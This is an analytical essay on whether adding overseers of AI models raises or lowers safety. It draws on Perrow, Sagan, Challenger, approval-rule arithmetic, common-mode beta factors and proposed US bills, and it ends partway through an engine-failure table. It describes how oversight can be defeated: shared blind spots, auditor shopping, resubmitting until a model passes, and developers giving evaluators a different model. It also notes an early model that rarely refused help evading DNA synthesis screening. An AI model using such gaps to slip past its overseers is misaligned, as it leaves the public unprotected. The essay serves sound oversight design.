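# How Redundant Safety Organizations Can Lower Reliability: Judging Whether Another AI Overseer Will Help

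## What redundancy is, and why Perrow and Sagan doubted it

In safety engineering, redundancy means having more than one unit able to do the same safety task, so that one can fail without the system failing. Two brake circuits give a car redundancy, and the checking of new AI models is increasingly redundant too. At least three bodies had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the time OpenAI released it on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the company's own tests, including those on biology, chemistry and hacking. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card also reports findings by the UK government's AI Security Institute on whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The third body, SecureBio, is an outside evaluator that looks for ways to misuse AI in biology. It got access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four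 days later and delivered its final report on November 13.

One of those findings mattered. It came from a SecureBio test that asks a model to help get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI has two layers of defence against this: the model is trained to refuse such requests, and separate programs called classifiers block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that with the classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, while test versions of earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the classifiers on, even the early version had refused everything, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's own staff might have caught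 the lapse before release anyway, but the ordinary argument for redundancy is that a second checker can catch such a lapse, as SecureBio did here.

All three are overseers, meaning bodies that check AI developers or their models. Other kinds exist as of December 2026. Some developers have safety boards, and the United States has its own government institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Outside evaluators include METR, whose tests Anthropic cites in its risk assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, and Apollo Research, which has a section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Auditors verify a developer's claims against a standard, and regulators enforce the law.

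Several overseers provide redundancy only where their tasks overlap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute both tested GPT-5's hacking, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards before OpenAI released it in 2025. Either could have caught a problem the other missed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reported on biology, while the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers breaking into computer networks. In that work, each backed up OpenAI but not the other.

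The number of overseers that examine a model is partly a political choice. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release. In October 2026 it dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### The sum for a second checker

Suppose an overseer misses 20% of dangerous models, meaning that it passes them. A second overseer is just as good, and its misses are unrelated to the first's. Out of 100 dangerous models, the first misses 20 and the second catches 16 of those, so the pair misses 4%, or 0.2 × 0.2. A third such overseer reduces this to 0.8%. In general, *n* independent overseers that each miss a share *p* will together miss *p* to the power *n*. Reliability, the probability that the whole arrangement does its safety task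 when needed, rises from 80% with one overseer to 96% with two and 99.2% with three.

The sum holds only if one alarm is enough. SecureBio could report what it found, but OpenAI decided what to do about it, and an alarm that nobody acts on does not reduce the danger. The sum also leaves out the opposite error, the wrongful block, in which an overseer stops something safe. A second body with the power to stop dangerous models could also stop harmless ones.

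The larger assumption is that the overseers fail independently, meaning that one overseer's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Suppose instead that both rely on much the same tests, and that the second misses half of the dangerous models the first missed. The pair then lets through 10% of dangerous models rather than 4%. If the second misses everything the first missed, the pair lets through 20%, the same as the first alone, and the second overseer adds expense without catching anything more.

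Engineers have relied on this multiplication for decades. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 wanted dependable answers from computers built from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave, so that a system could be more reliable than any of its parts.

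Engineers can also use redundancy to *prove* reliability on paper. If one component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two that fail independently have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, and engineers can calculate this without running a hundred million tests. American aviation regulators ask for no more than one failure in a billion hours from each safety-critical part of an airliner, and Downer argues that redundancy is what makes such a figure plausible.

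The figure is only as good as the assumption that failures are independent. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747, which can fly relatively safely on one engine, lost all four over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided down out of the ash cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta.

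### Landau's defence of duplication

In everyday speech "redundant" means superfluous, and government reformers have often seen two agencies with the same job that way. The political scientist Martin Landau instead adopted the engineers' view, that redundancy can make a system more reliable, in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It begins with an emergency landing on a flight Landau took. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, and the pilot later explained that other features of the aircraft had made up for it. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner "is a very redundant system", and that this makes it both reliable and adaptable. Landau thought redundancy could make public agencies more reliable too, so overlap between them did not prove waste.

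Landau also argued that a policy put into effect is an experiment, since nobody can be sure beforehand that it will work, and that an experiment needs something to compare it with. Landau therefore wanted several competing strategies to run separately at the same time. If an organization had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts," Landau warned, "error could not be detected." Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, a post on American defence procurement, quotes the passage and applies it to the F-35 fighter, where a single programme with no rival leaves little to judge the results against.

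This second argument holds even if the calculation is quite doubtful. A lone overseer can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. A second one, even if it shares many of the first one's blind spots, will sometimes disagree, and each disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is mistaken. But the second overseer must reach its own view, which is why Landau insisted on separateness.

The comparison with an airliner is imperfect because an agency, unlike a rudder with backup controls, usually knows when another agency is checking the same thing and may behave differently as a result.

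### Perrow's accidents and Sagan's guards

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts with an everyday example, in which a person has to get to a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, and the person rushes out, leaving the keys to the car and the flat inside. A friend has the spare key. The neighbour's car is out of order. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, and because the buses have stopped, no taxis are available. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but the failures combine to ruin the morning. Two of the backups are also connected, because a taxi can replace the bus only while most people are taking the bus.

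Perrow argued that some technologies are like this throughout. They have interactive complexity: their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. They also have tight coupling, which means there is too little slack between the parts to stop a failure from spreading. In such a system, several small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it results from the nature of the system, though it may still be rare. Redundancy can make matters worse, because every backup is another part with its own connections to the rest. Downer reports that Perrow thought the Space Shuttle had so much redundancy that even its designers could not fully predict how it would work.

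Other researchers read the evidence more optimistically. They studied organizations that handle hazardous technology with few accidents, and credited redundancy as one reason for the good record. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarizes the practices they credited, which include "multiple and independent channels" of communication and decision-making, a strong safety culture, constant training and the authority to act on the spot.

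The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since few organizations have stronger reasons to avoid an accident than those that handle nuclear weapons. Sagan still found a record of close calls, some of which began with false signals from the warning and backup systems themselves, and he agreed more with Perrow.

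Sagan's best-known statement of the problem came after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards around nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) asked whether more guards would make the plants more secure and gave three reasons they might not.

- **Common-mode failure** is one cause that makes all the supposedly separate units fail together, as when one jet engine explodes and destroys the others.
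- **Social shirking** is Sagan's term for units doing less because they believe others will do the task, as a proofreader may skim a page that two colleagues have already read.
- **Overcompensation** is taking more risk because a safeguard has been added, as when parents leave aspirin out of the medicine cabinet because the bottle has a childproof cap.

The engine and aspirin examples are Sagan's, from passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Sagan cites research finding that laws requiring the caps led to more child poisonings. He also explains that engineers had missed the second item because their redundant units are mostly inanimate and "unaware of each other's existence", whereas guards and agencies know about one another.

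The mechanisms can be hard to recognize in a particular accident. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. That may be right, but they may also all have worked from the same misleading documents, which would make it a common-mode failure. We can't tell which it was from the number of reviewers. Norman also adds a fourth problem to Sagan's list, which is that the most dedicated workers will bypass a safeguard that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

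### When one more overseer helps

Sagan warns that extra guards can backfire, but does not advise against hiring them. Bunn (2004) makes this point in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal, and then gives reasons why adding guards may improve each guard's work. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned; a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force also makes it possible to require that nobody handle a critical task alone. And one traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

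Bunn's reply also gives a reason to doubt that adding guards helps. A plant that adds guards in a hurry may do it with longer shifts, weaker background checks or shorter training, which makes every guard less effective for reasons unrelated to shirking. Bunn wrote that there was no public data on how strong any of these effects were, and that their strength could not be worked out from first principles.

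Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, find that a second component generally makes a mechanical system less likely to fail, even though redundant components seldom fail independently, since the same outside loads may act on both. The result is less certain with people, because they may change their behavior. A later computer simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

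Adding an overseer can therefore raise reliability or lower it. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, a formal model built on Sagan's argument, the result depends on two effects: there are more units to catch a danger, but each unit may be more likely to fail because it relies on the others. Suppose a second overseer joins the overseer that misses 20% when it works alone, and their misses are independent. If both relax until each misses 30%, the pair misses only 9%, which is still better than the single overseer. If both relax until each misses half, the pair misses 25%, which is worse.

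## Set the approval rule: all must agree, or one is enough

The second overseer cut misses from 20% to 4% when one alarm was enough to stop a release. Suppose instead that a developer may release a model if either overseer approves it. A dangerous model then gets out unless both overseers catch it. Both catch it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the pair misses 36%. That is nearly double the 20% that the first overseer misses alone, even though the second is as skilled and independent as before.

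The effect of adding an overseer depends on the rule for combining the overseers' verdicts. Under *conjunctive approval*, every overseer must approve, so any one can block. Under *disjunctive approval*, one overseer's approval is enough. Voting rules, such as two out of three, fall in between.

### The error rates under each rule

Let *m* be the chance that an overseer misses a dangerous model, and *b* the chance that it wrongly blocks a safe one. Suppose *n* overseers have the same error rates and judge independently.

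When all *n* overseers must approve a model, a dangerous one gets through with probability *m*ⁿ, as in the earlier calculation for a second checker. A safe model also needs every overseer's approval, so the rule blocks 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ of safe models.

Under disjunctive approval, one overseer's approval is enough. A dangerous model gets through unless every overseer catches it, which happens for 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ of dangerous models. A safe model is blocked only if every overseer blocks it, which has probability *b*ⁿ.

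With two-of-three approval, a dangerous model gets through if exactly two overseers miss it or if all three do. Exactly two can miss it in three ways, each with probability *m*²(1 − *m*), and all three miss it with probability *m*³, for a total of 3*m*² − 2*m*³. By the same reasoning, the rule blocks a fraction 3*b*² − 2*b*³ of safe models.

The table gives the results when each overseer misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones.

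| Rule | Dangerous models passed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 20% | 10% |
| Three overseers, conjunctive | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three overseers, two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three overseers, disjunctive | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three overseers to approve a model stops nearly all dangerous models but also blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones. If one approval is enough, safe models are almost never blocked, but almost half of the dangerous ones get through. Requiring two of three approvals, the kind of majority vote von Neumann proposed for unreliable computers, produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single overseer. This works only because each overseer is right more often than wrong. If each missed 60% of dangerous models, a two-of-three vote would miss about 65%.

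The first and last of the three-overseer rules are easy to confuse because "one is enough" describes both. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, sort military redundancy partly by whether a commander can use the work of every unit or needs only the best result among them. For instance, an order sent over several communication lines has to arrive by only one. If overseers are there to give warnings, one warning should be enough to stop a release, so the approval rule is conjunctive. If they are there to give permits, one permit is enough to allow the release, so the rule is disjunctive.

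### How the cost of each error picks the rule

Suppose 1,000 models come up for review and 50 of them are dangerous. Two-of-three approval passes about 5 of the dangerous models and blocks about 27 of the safe ones. Unanimous approval passes fewer than one dangerous model but blocks about 257 safe ones. Switching from two-of-three to unanimous approval therefore blocks about 48 more safe models for each additional dangerous model it stops. The switch is justified only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

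When one approval is enough, about 24 dangerous models pass and one safe model is blocked. Requiring two of three approvals instead blocks only about 1.3 more safe models for each additional dangerous model it stops. So with these error rates, the one-approval rule is the best choice only when passing a dangerous model is about as bad as blocking a safe one.

More generally, the expected harm per model is *d* × *M* × *C* + (1 − *d*) × *B* × *c*. Here *d* is the share of models that are dangerous, *M* and *B* are the rule's rates of misses and wrongful blocks, and *C* and *c* are the harm from one miss and from one wrongful block. The share matters as much as the harm from each error. If only 5 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a miss must be about 500 times as harmful as a wrongful block before conjunctive approval beats two-of-three approval.

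Nobody knows these numbers for AI, but the proposed laws contain some of the same reasoning. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Mitigation is acceptable under the bill if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of each.

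Suppose a miss costs $1 billion and, as before, 50 models in 1,000 are dangerous. If a wrongful block costs $10 million, the ratio is 100 and requiring every overseer to approve is best. If it costs $100 million, the ratio is 10 and requiring two of three to approve is better. A quick appeal shortens wrongful blocks and so lowers their cost, which can change which rule is best even if no overseer gets better at spotting danger.

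### NASA, Challenger and the two kinds of error

Engineers face the same trade-off with valves. When two valves are in series on a pipe, either can shut off the flow, but both must open to start it. The second valve is therefore a backup for stopping the flow, but a single valve stuck closed prevents it from starting. Putting the valves on parallel branches has the opposite effect, because either can start the flow but one stuck open prevents it from being stopped.

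Landau's argument for overlapping agencies needed the same distinction. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) builds on Landau's work with a theory that covers both type I and type II errors, and applies it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A launch agency can err by launching when it should wait or by waiting when it could safely launch. Requiring approvals in series, where all must agree, makes the first error rarer and the second more common, while parallel approvals, where one is enough, do the reverse.

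On paper, NASA's launch process was in series, meaning that all the reviewers had to agree before a launch. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, recommended against launching the next morning because cold could stop the rubber seals in the booster joints from working. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' original advice.

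So the formula for conjunctive approval would have overestimated NASA's reliability. One unit said no but changed its answer under pressure, and the units above it never received the warning. Thiokol engineers also testified that they felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally the people who wanted to launch had to prove it safe.

The commission found that cuts in safety staff at Marshall and at headquarters had weakened NASA's checks. After the accident, NASA set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. In Heimann's terms, an office that can hold up a launch is one more unit in series. It should prevent some bad launches while delaying some good ones. Those delays matter politically because people see them at once but can't identify the accidents they prevented.

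### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same choice in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a hierarchy, in which a lower and then a higher screener must both approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which either screener can approve it alone. If each screener approves a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*².

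If each screener would approve a good project 90% of the time, the hierarchy approves it 81% of the time and the polyarchy 99%. If each would approve a bad project 20% of the time, the figures are 4% and 36%. The polyarchy always approves more good projects and more bad ones, so it does better when most projects are good, and the hierarchy does better when most are bad. Sah and Stiglitz likened the polyarchy to a market, where an inventor turned down by one firm can try another. That second chance is a strength for ordinary products, since a bad one usually loses only its backers' money. It is much less attractive when a single bad approval could harm thousands of outsiders.

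The approval rule also affects how strict each overseer needs to be. Suppose we want three independent overseers to pass no more than 10% of dangerous models. If all three must approve a model, each could miss 46% of the dangerous ones and the group would still meet the target. If one approval is enough, each could miss only about 3.5%. An overseer that is strict enough under the first rule may be far too lax under the second, so we can learn little from its past accuracy until we know which rule will apply.

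### Who can stop a release now

The developer can always stop its own model. For example, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The American government can also hold up a release in practice. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman saying that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress also notes that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic two weeks before the limited release. That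 may help explain why a developer would treat a request almost as an order.

In effect, both the developer and the government must approve. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio can warn either of them but cannot stop anything themselves.

Congress is considering more formal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but their approval rules differ.

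- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.
- **The FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent verification organizations, but has no binding federal safety standards. In the July text, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, a developer needs no permission to release a model. The Commerce Secretary can suspend one after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.
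- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

The licence in MONITOR and the emergency order in FRONTIER both give the government a veto, but a model that nobody has examined stays unreleased under the licence and can be released under the emergency order. Suppose the regulator has enough staff to examine only half of all models, and misses 20% of the dangerous ones it does examine. Emergency orders alone would let through 60% of dangerous models, including all those in the unexamined half. A licence would let through only 10%, but it would also hold up 55% of the safe ones.

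The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal regulation, raises this staffing problem. It argues that a release requirement has force only if CAISI, the government's testing institute, can keep pace with every frontier release. Otherwise, a regulator under pressure to clear a backlog might approve models it has barely examined, and a licence would then be little better than an emergency order. The paper also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

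The burden of proof also differs. A licence normally requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough. Under FRONTIER's July text, if the developer contests a temporary order, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The government is then in a position somewhat like that of the Thiokol engineers, except that the Secretary can stop the model before having to defend the decision.

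### How many bodies hold a veto

A new law can also reduce the number of bodies able to block a model. Under FRONTIER's July text, any part of the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's emergency order. An informal hold like the one on GPT-5.6 would have no legal force if it rested on that ground. The Secretary must consult the official in charge of AI security but does not need that official's agreement, so only the Secretary has a veto.

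Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If Congress passed it alongside the July version of FRONTIER, it would need to draft the two carefully, because FRONTIER recognizes another law's power to restrict models on this ground only if that law expressly refers to FRONTIER's section on emergency orders.

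Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Having one agency in charge reduces wrongful blocks and makes it clear who is responsible, but if that agency misses a dangerous model, nobody else in government can stop it.

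State governments might hold vetoes as well. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE's sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could therefore add stronger protections, perhaps including their own approvals. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would have let Washington block models while overriding state AI laws. Two bills with the same federal veto can thus produce quite different error rates, depending on how many states can also block a model.

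### When the developer can choose who approves

If a developer can choose who approves its model, a rule that looks strict because it requires independent approval may in practice need only one approver to agree. Suppose a law requires a certificate from any one of three licensed auditors, and a developer can quietly go to the next auditor after a refusal. If each auditor independently misses 20% of dangerous models, the developer can get a certificate for 48.8% of them.

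The developer may not need to try several auditors if it knows their reputations. If the three auditors miss 10%, 20% and 40% of dangerous models, it can go straight to the third and have a 40% chance of getting a dangerous model approved. Trying all three raises the chance to about 57%. Licensing a fourth auditor, however good, can raise these chances but not lower them, because the developer doesn't have to use it.

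This matters now because developers are hiring auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. FRONTIER's July text requires large developers to hire a third party to audit each year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still hires the auditor.

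Supporters of a market for verification expect competition to improve the checking. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But if developers choose verifiers who offer an easy pass, verifiers will compete to be lenient. Verifiers have a reason to be careful if they can lose their licence over a bad verdict.

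Several provisions in FRONTIER's July text would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable assessment. A verification organization must send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide an unfavourable one. The government can order a new assessment to check an earlier result. It can also revoke an organization's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the text protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, so much of the pressure on them would have to come from the threat of losing their licence.

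A developer may be able to choose a jurisdiction in much the same way. If a model's parameters can be legally published in one country, people elsewhere can often download them, so the strictest regulator's refusal does little to keep the model from them. Clauses that count compliance with one law as compliance with another can have a similar effect if one law is stricter than the other.

The same pattern arises among competing developers even when none of them shops around for approval. Suppose five developers can each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each decides alone whether to release its own. If each has an independent 20% chance of missing the danger, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases its model. A regulator whose approval all five need would help, because a single correct judgment about that ability could stop all five models.

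### Advice without a veto

In most outside evaluation of AI, the evaluator reports a problem and someone else decides what to do, so neither formula applies. Suppose the developer misses 20% of dangerous models, an outside adviser independently catches 80% of those, and the developer acts on a share *h* of the adviser's warnings. Together they miss 0.2 × (1 − 0.8*h*) of dangerous models. If the developer acts on every warning, they miss 4%, the same as if both had to approve. If it acts on half, they miss 12%, and if it acts on none, they miss 20%, the same as the developer alone.

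Readers can learn little about *h* from published accounts of an evaluator's tests, because *h* depends on the developer. OpenAI did act on SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could make the repair before release and apparently didn't have to give up the launch. A warning that required a developer to abandon a finished model would be a much harder test.

Advice has one advantage over a veto. If the adviser supplies evidence that the developer can check, the developer may be able to act on the true alarms and dismiss the false ones. In the ideal case, the pair would miss only 4% of dangerous models and block 10% of safe ones, the same share the developer would block alone. With two vetoes, they would block 19% of safe models. But this requires the developer to judge fairly a warning that could cost it a lot of money, and the usual reason for having outside overseers is that developers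 may not judge such warnings fairly.

Under FRONTIER's July text, a verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The organization can't block the model, but the developer is no longer the only one who decides whether to act on the warning.

### Delay and the pressure to say yes

When all overseers must agree, each one added makes approval slower and more likely to block a safe model. If each overseer independently blocks 10% of safe models, five of them together block 41%, and ten block 65%. When overseers work one after another, their delays also add up. Developers, customers and politicians will then press them to be less strict, and an overseer that has repeatedly held up harmless models will find it harder to insist on holding up the next one. The Challenger commission described similar pressure from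 NASA's ambitious launch schedule.

Overseers can become much less careful before the benefit of requiring them all to agree disappears. Three independent overseers who must all approve do worse than one careful overseer who misses 20% of problems only if each of the three misses more than 58%. But schedule pressure tends to affect all three at once, and then their misses are no longer independent. Each may also relax because it expects the others to check. The 58% figure therefore overstates the margin of safety.

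Some of the delay is avoidable. If overseers test at the same time, the wait is only as long as the slowest overseer takes. A law can also make it easy to pause a release and harder to stop it permanently. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Secretary can issue a temporary order on a preliminary judgment, but it lapses after 45 days at most. Stopping the model for longer requires a full written finding, and that order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on the facts at that time.

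The same approach could work with three overseers, where any one could impose a pause but two would have to agree to extend it. With the error rates used above, 27.1% of safe models would face a pause, but only 2.8% would face a longer block. The pause is useful only if the overseers use it to run further tests. If they learned nothing during it, 10.4% of dangerous models would still get through, the same as under an ordinary two-of-three vote.

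Appeals and second attempts need limits for a similar reason. If an overseer's verdict depends partly on chance, a developer can resubmit the same model until it passes. With an overseer that misses 20% of dangerous models, three independent attempts give a dangerous model a 48.8% chance of passing at least once, the same as trying three such auditors. FRONTIER's July text limits repeat requests to lift emergency orders. After refusing one, the Secretary can summarily reject another request that rests on no substantially new facts. The Secretary also can't follow one temporary order with another against the same activity unless the circumstances have materially changed.

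## Find faults that could defeat every overseer at once

Most of the calculations so far assume that overseers make their mistakes independently. If they all share a weakness, an extra overseer catches fewer dangerous models than those calculations predict, though it doesn't let more of them through. But an extra overseer can also introduce a new fault, such as leaking the model it is testing, and that may make the whole arrangement less safe.

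People often call both shared weaknesses and new faults common-mode failure, but a shared weakness is a reason to make overseers less alike, while a new fault may be a reason to have fewer overseers.

### The beta factor

Engineers measure a shared weakness with the *beta factor*, the fraction of a unit's failures that have a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI auditors.

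If an overseer misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models and its beta is 0.3, six of those misses have a cause that defeats every other overseer too, perhaps a dangerous ability that none of their tests can bring out. The other 14 are the overseer's own mistakes. A second overseer with the same error rates misses the same six and, by chance, about two of the 14. Together they miss about eight of the 100, twice as many as two independent overseers would.

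A third overseer lowers this only to 6.3%, and no number of overseers can bring it below 6%. In general, if each overseer misses a share *m* of dangerous models, *n* overseers together miss β*m* + (1 − β*m*)*q*ⁿ, where *q* is the chance that an overseer misses a model that the common cause doesn't hide, (1 − β)*m* / (1 − β*m*). As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero, so the share missed approaches β*m*.

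So making two overseers less alike can help more than adding a third. If beta falls from 0.3 to 0.1, two overseers miss 5.3%, which is less than any number of overseers would miss at a beta of 0.3.

All this applies to conjunctive approval, where any overseer can block a model. When one approval is enough, a shared weakness helps a little. The pair misses 32% of dangerous models instead of 36%, because the overseers' mistakes fall more often on the same models.

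### Three hydraulic systems and one explosion

In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but the pilots needed hydraulic pressure to steer. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, each with its own backup pumps, fluid reservoirs and power sources. The manufacturer had designed it to resist shrapnel, but shrapnel from the engine cut all three systems.

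Downer recounts that the industry was so sure such a failure was impossible that it had not trained pilots for it. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the remaining engines, and saved some of the passengers.

The DC-10 had plenty of redundant pumps and reservoirs, so counting them would not have revealed its weakness. An engineer had to start from an event, such as an exploding engine, and ask which parts it could damage.

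Shared weaknesses can also come from a common design or shared maintenance. On the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main guidance computer and its backup ran the same software, and both shut down within milliseconds of each other when they met a number too big for it. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same maintenance workers had refitted the oil lines on all three without the rings that stop leaks.

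Engineers try to prevent this by making backups different from each other. They may give the work to separate teams, or require each team to use a different method. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so a problem that disrupts one instrument may leave the others working. Downer reports that in experiments, diverse backups were safer than identical ones, but not as safe as fully independent ones would be.

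One reason overseers fail together is that some problems are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In their own model, one auditor that shares no components with the AI system it checks does better than any number of auditors that do. But they acknowledge that the model leaves out the difficulty of cases, and that auditors with nothing in common can still miss the same hard ones.

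It isn't always obvious what counts as separate, either. American and European regulators had identically worded rules for separating the redundant wiring of the Boeing 747-400, but the Europeans read theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the approval process.

AI overseers can share test questions and methods. If they automate their checks with similar AI models, they can share those models' errors too. They may also rely on the same evidence from the developer. If a developer gives three evaluators a version of the model that differs from the one it releases, all three can be wrong about the released model, even if they have separate staff, funding and tests.

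### How to estimate beta for a pair of overseers

Aircraft parts fail so rarely that engineers have trouble measuring common causes of failure directly. Overseers that miss 20% of dangerous models would be much easier to study. Someone could give two of them the same seeded faults (known defects planted as a test) and count how many both miss.

Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of 300 seeded faults. About 12 faults would get past both if their misses were independent, and about 24 would if beta were 0.3. With only 100 seeded faults, those numbers would be about 4 and 8, and chance could easily account for the difference.

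The share of the first overseer's misses that the second also misses gives beta. In the earlier example, the second misses half of what the first misses, so the pair misses 10%. Beta is then about 0.43, and a third overseer of the same kind would lower the misses only to about 8.8%.

Such a trial also tests an overseer that has had little to do. In 1995 the American aviation regulator criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because its backup part was so rarely used that it could break without anyone noticing. But people can plant only the faults they know how to make, so if they share a blind spot with the overseers, the trial's estimate of beta will be too low.

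### When another engine makes an aircraft less safe

Sagan's engine example, which Farnam Street reprints, shows how an added unit can introduce a fault. An extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop, but it is also one more engine that could explode or start a fire and destroy the aircraft.

Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and its engines fail independently. On a given flight, each engine has a 10% chance of stopping harmlessly and a 1% chance of failing in a way that destroys the aircraft. These rates are far higher than a real engine's, but they make the pattern easy to see.

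| Engines | All stop harmlessly | At least one destroys the aircraft | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Two | 1% | 1.99% | 2.99% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.97% | 3.07% |
| Four | 0.01% | 3.94% | 3.95% |

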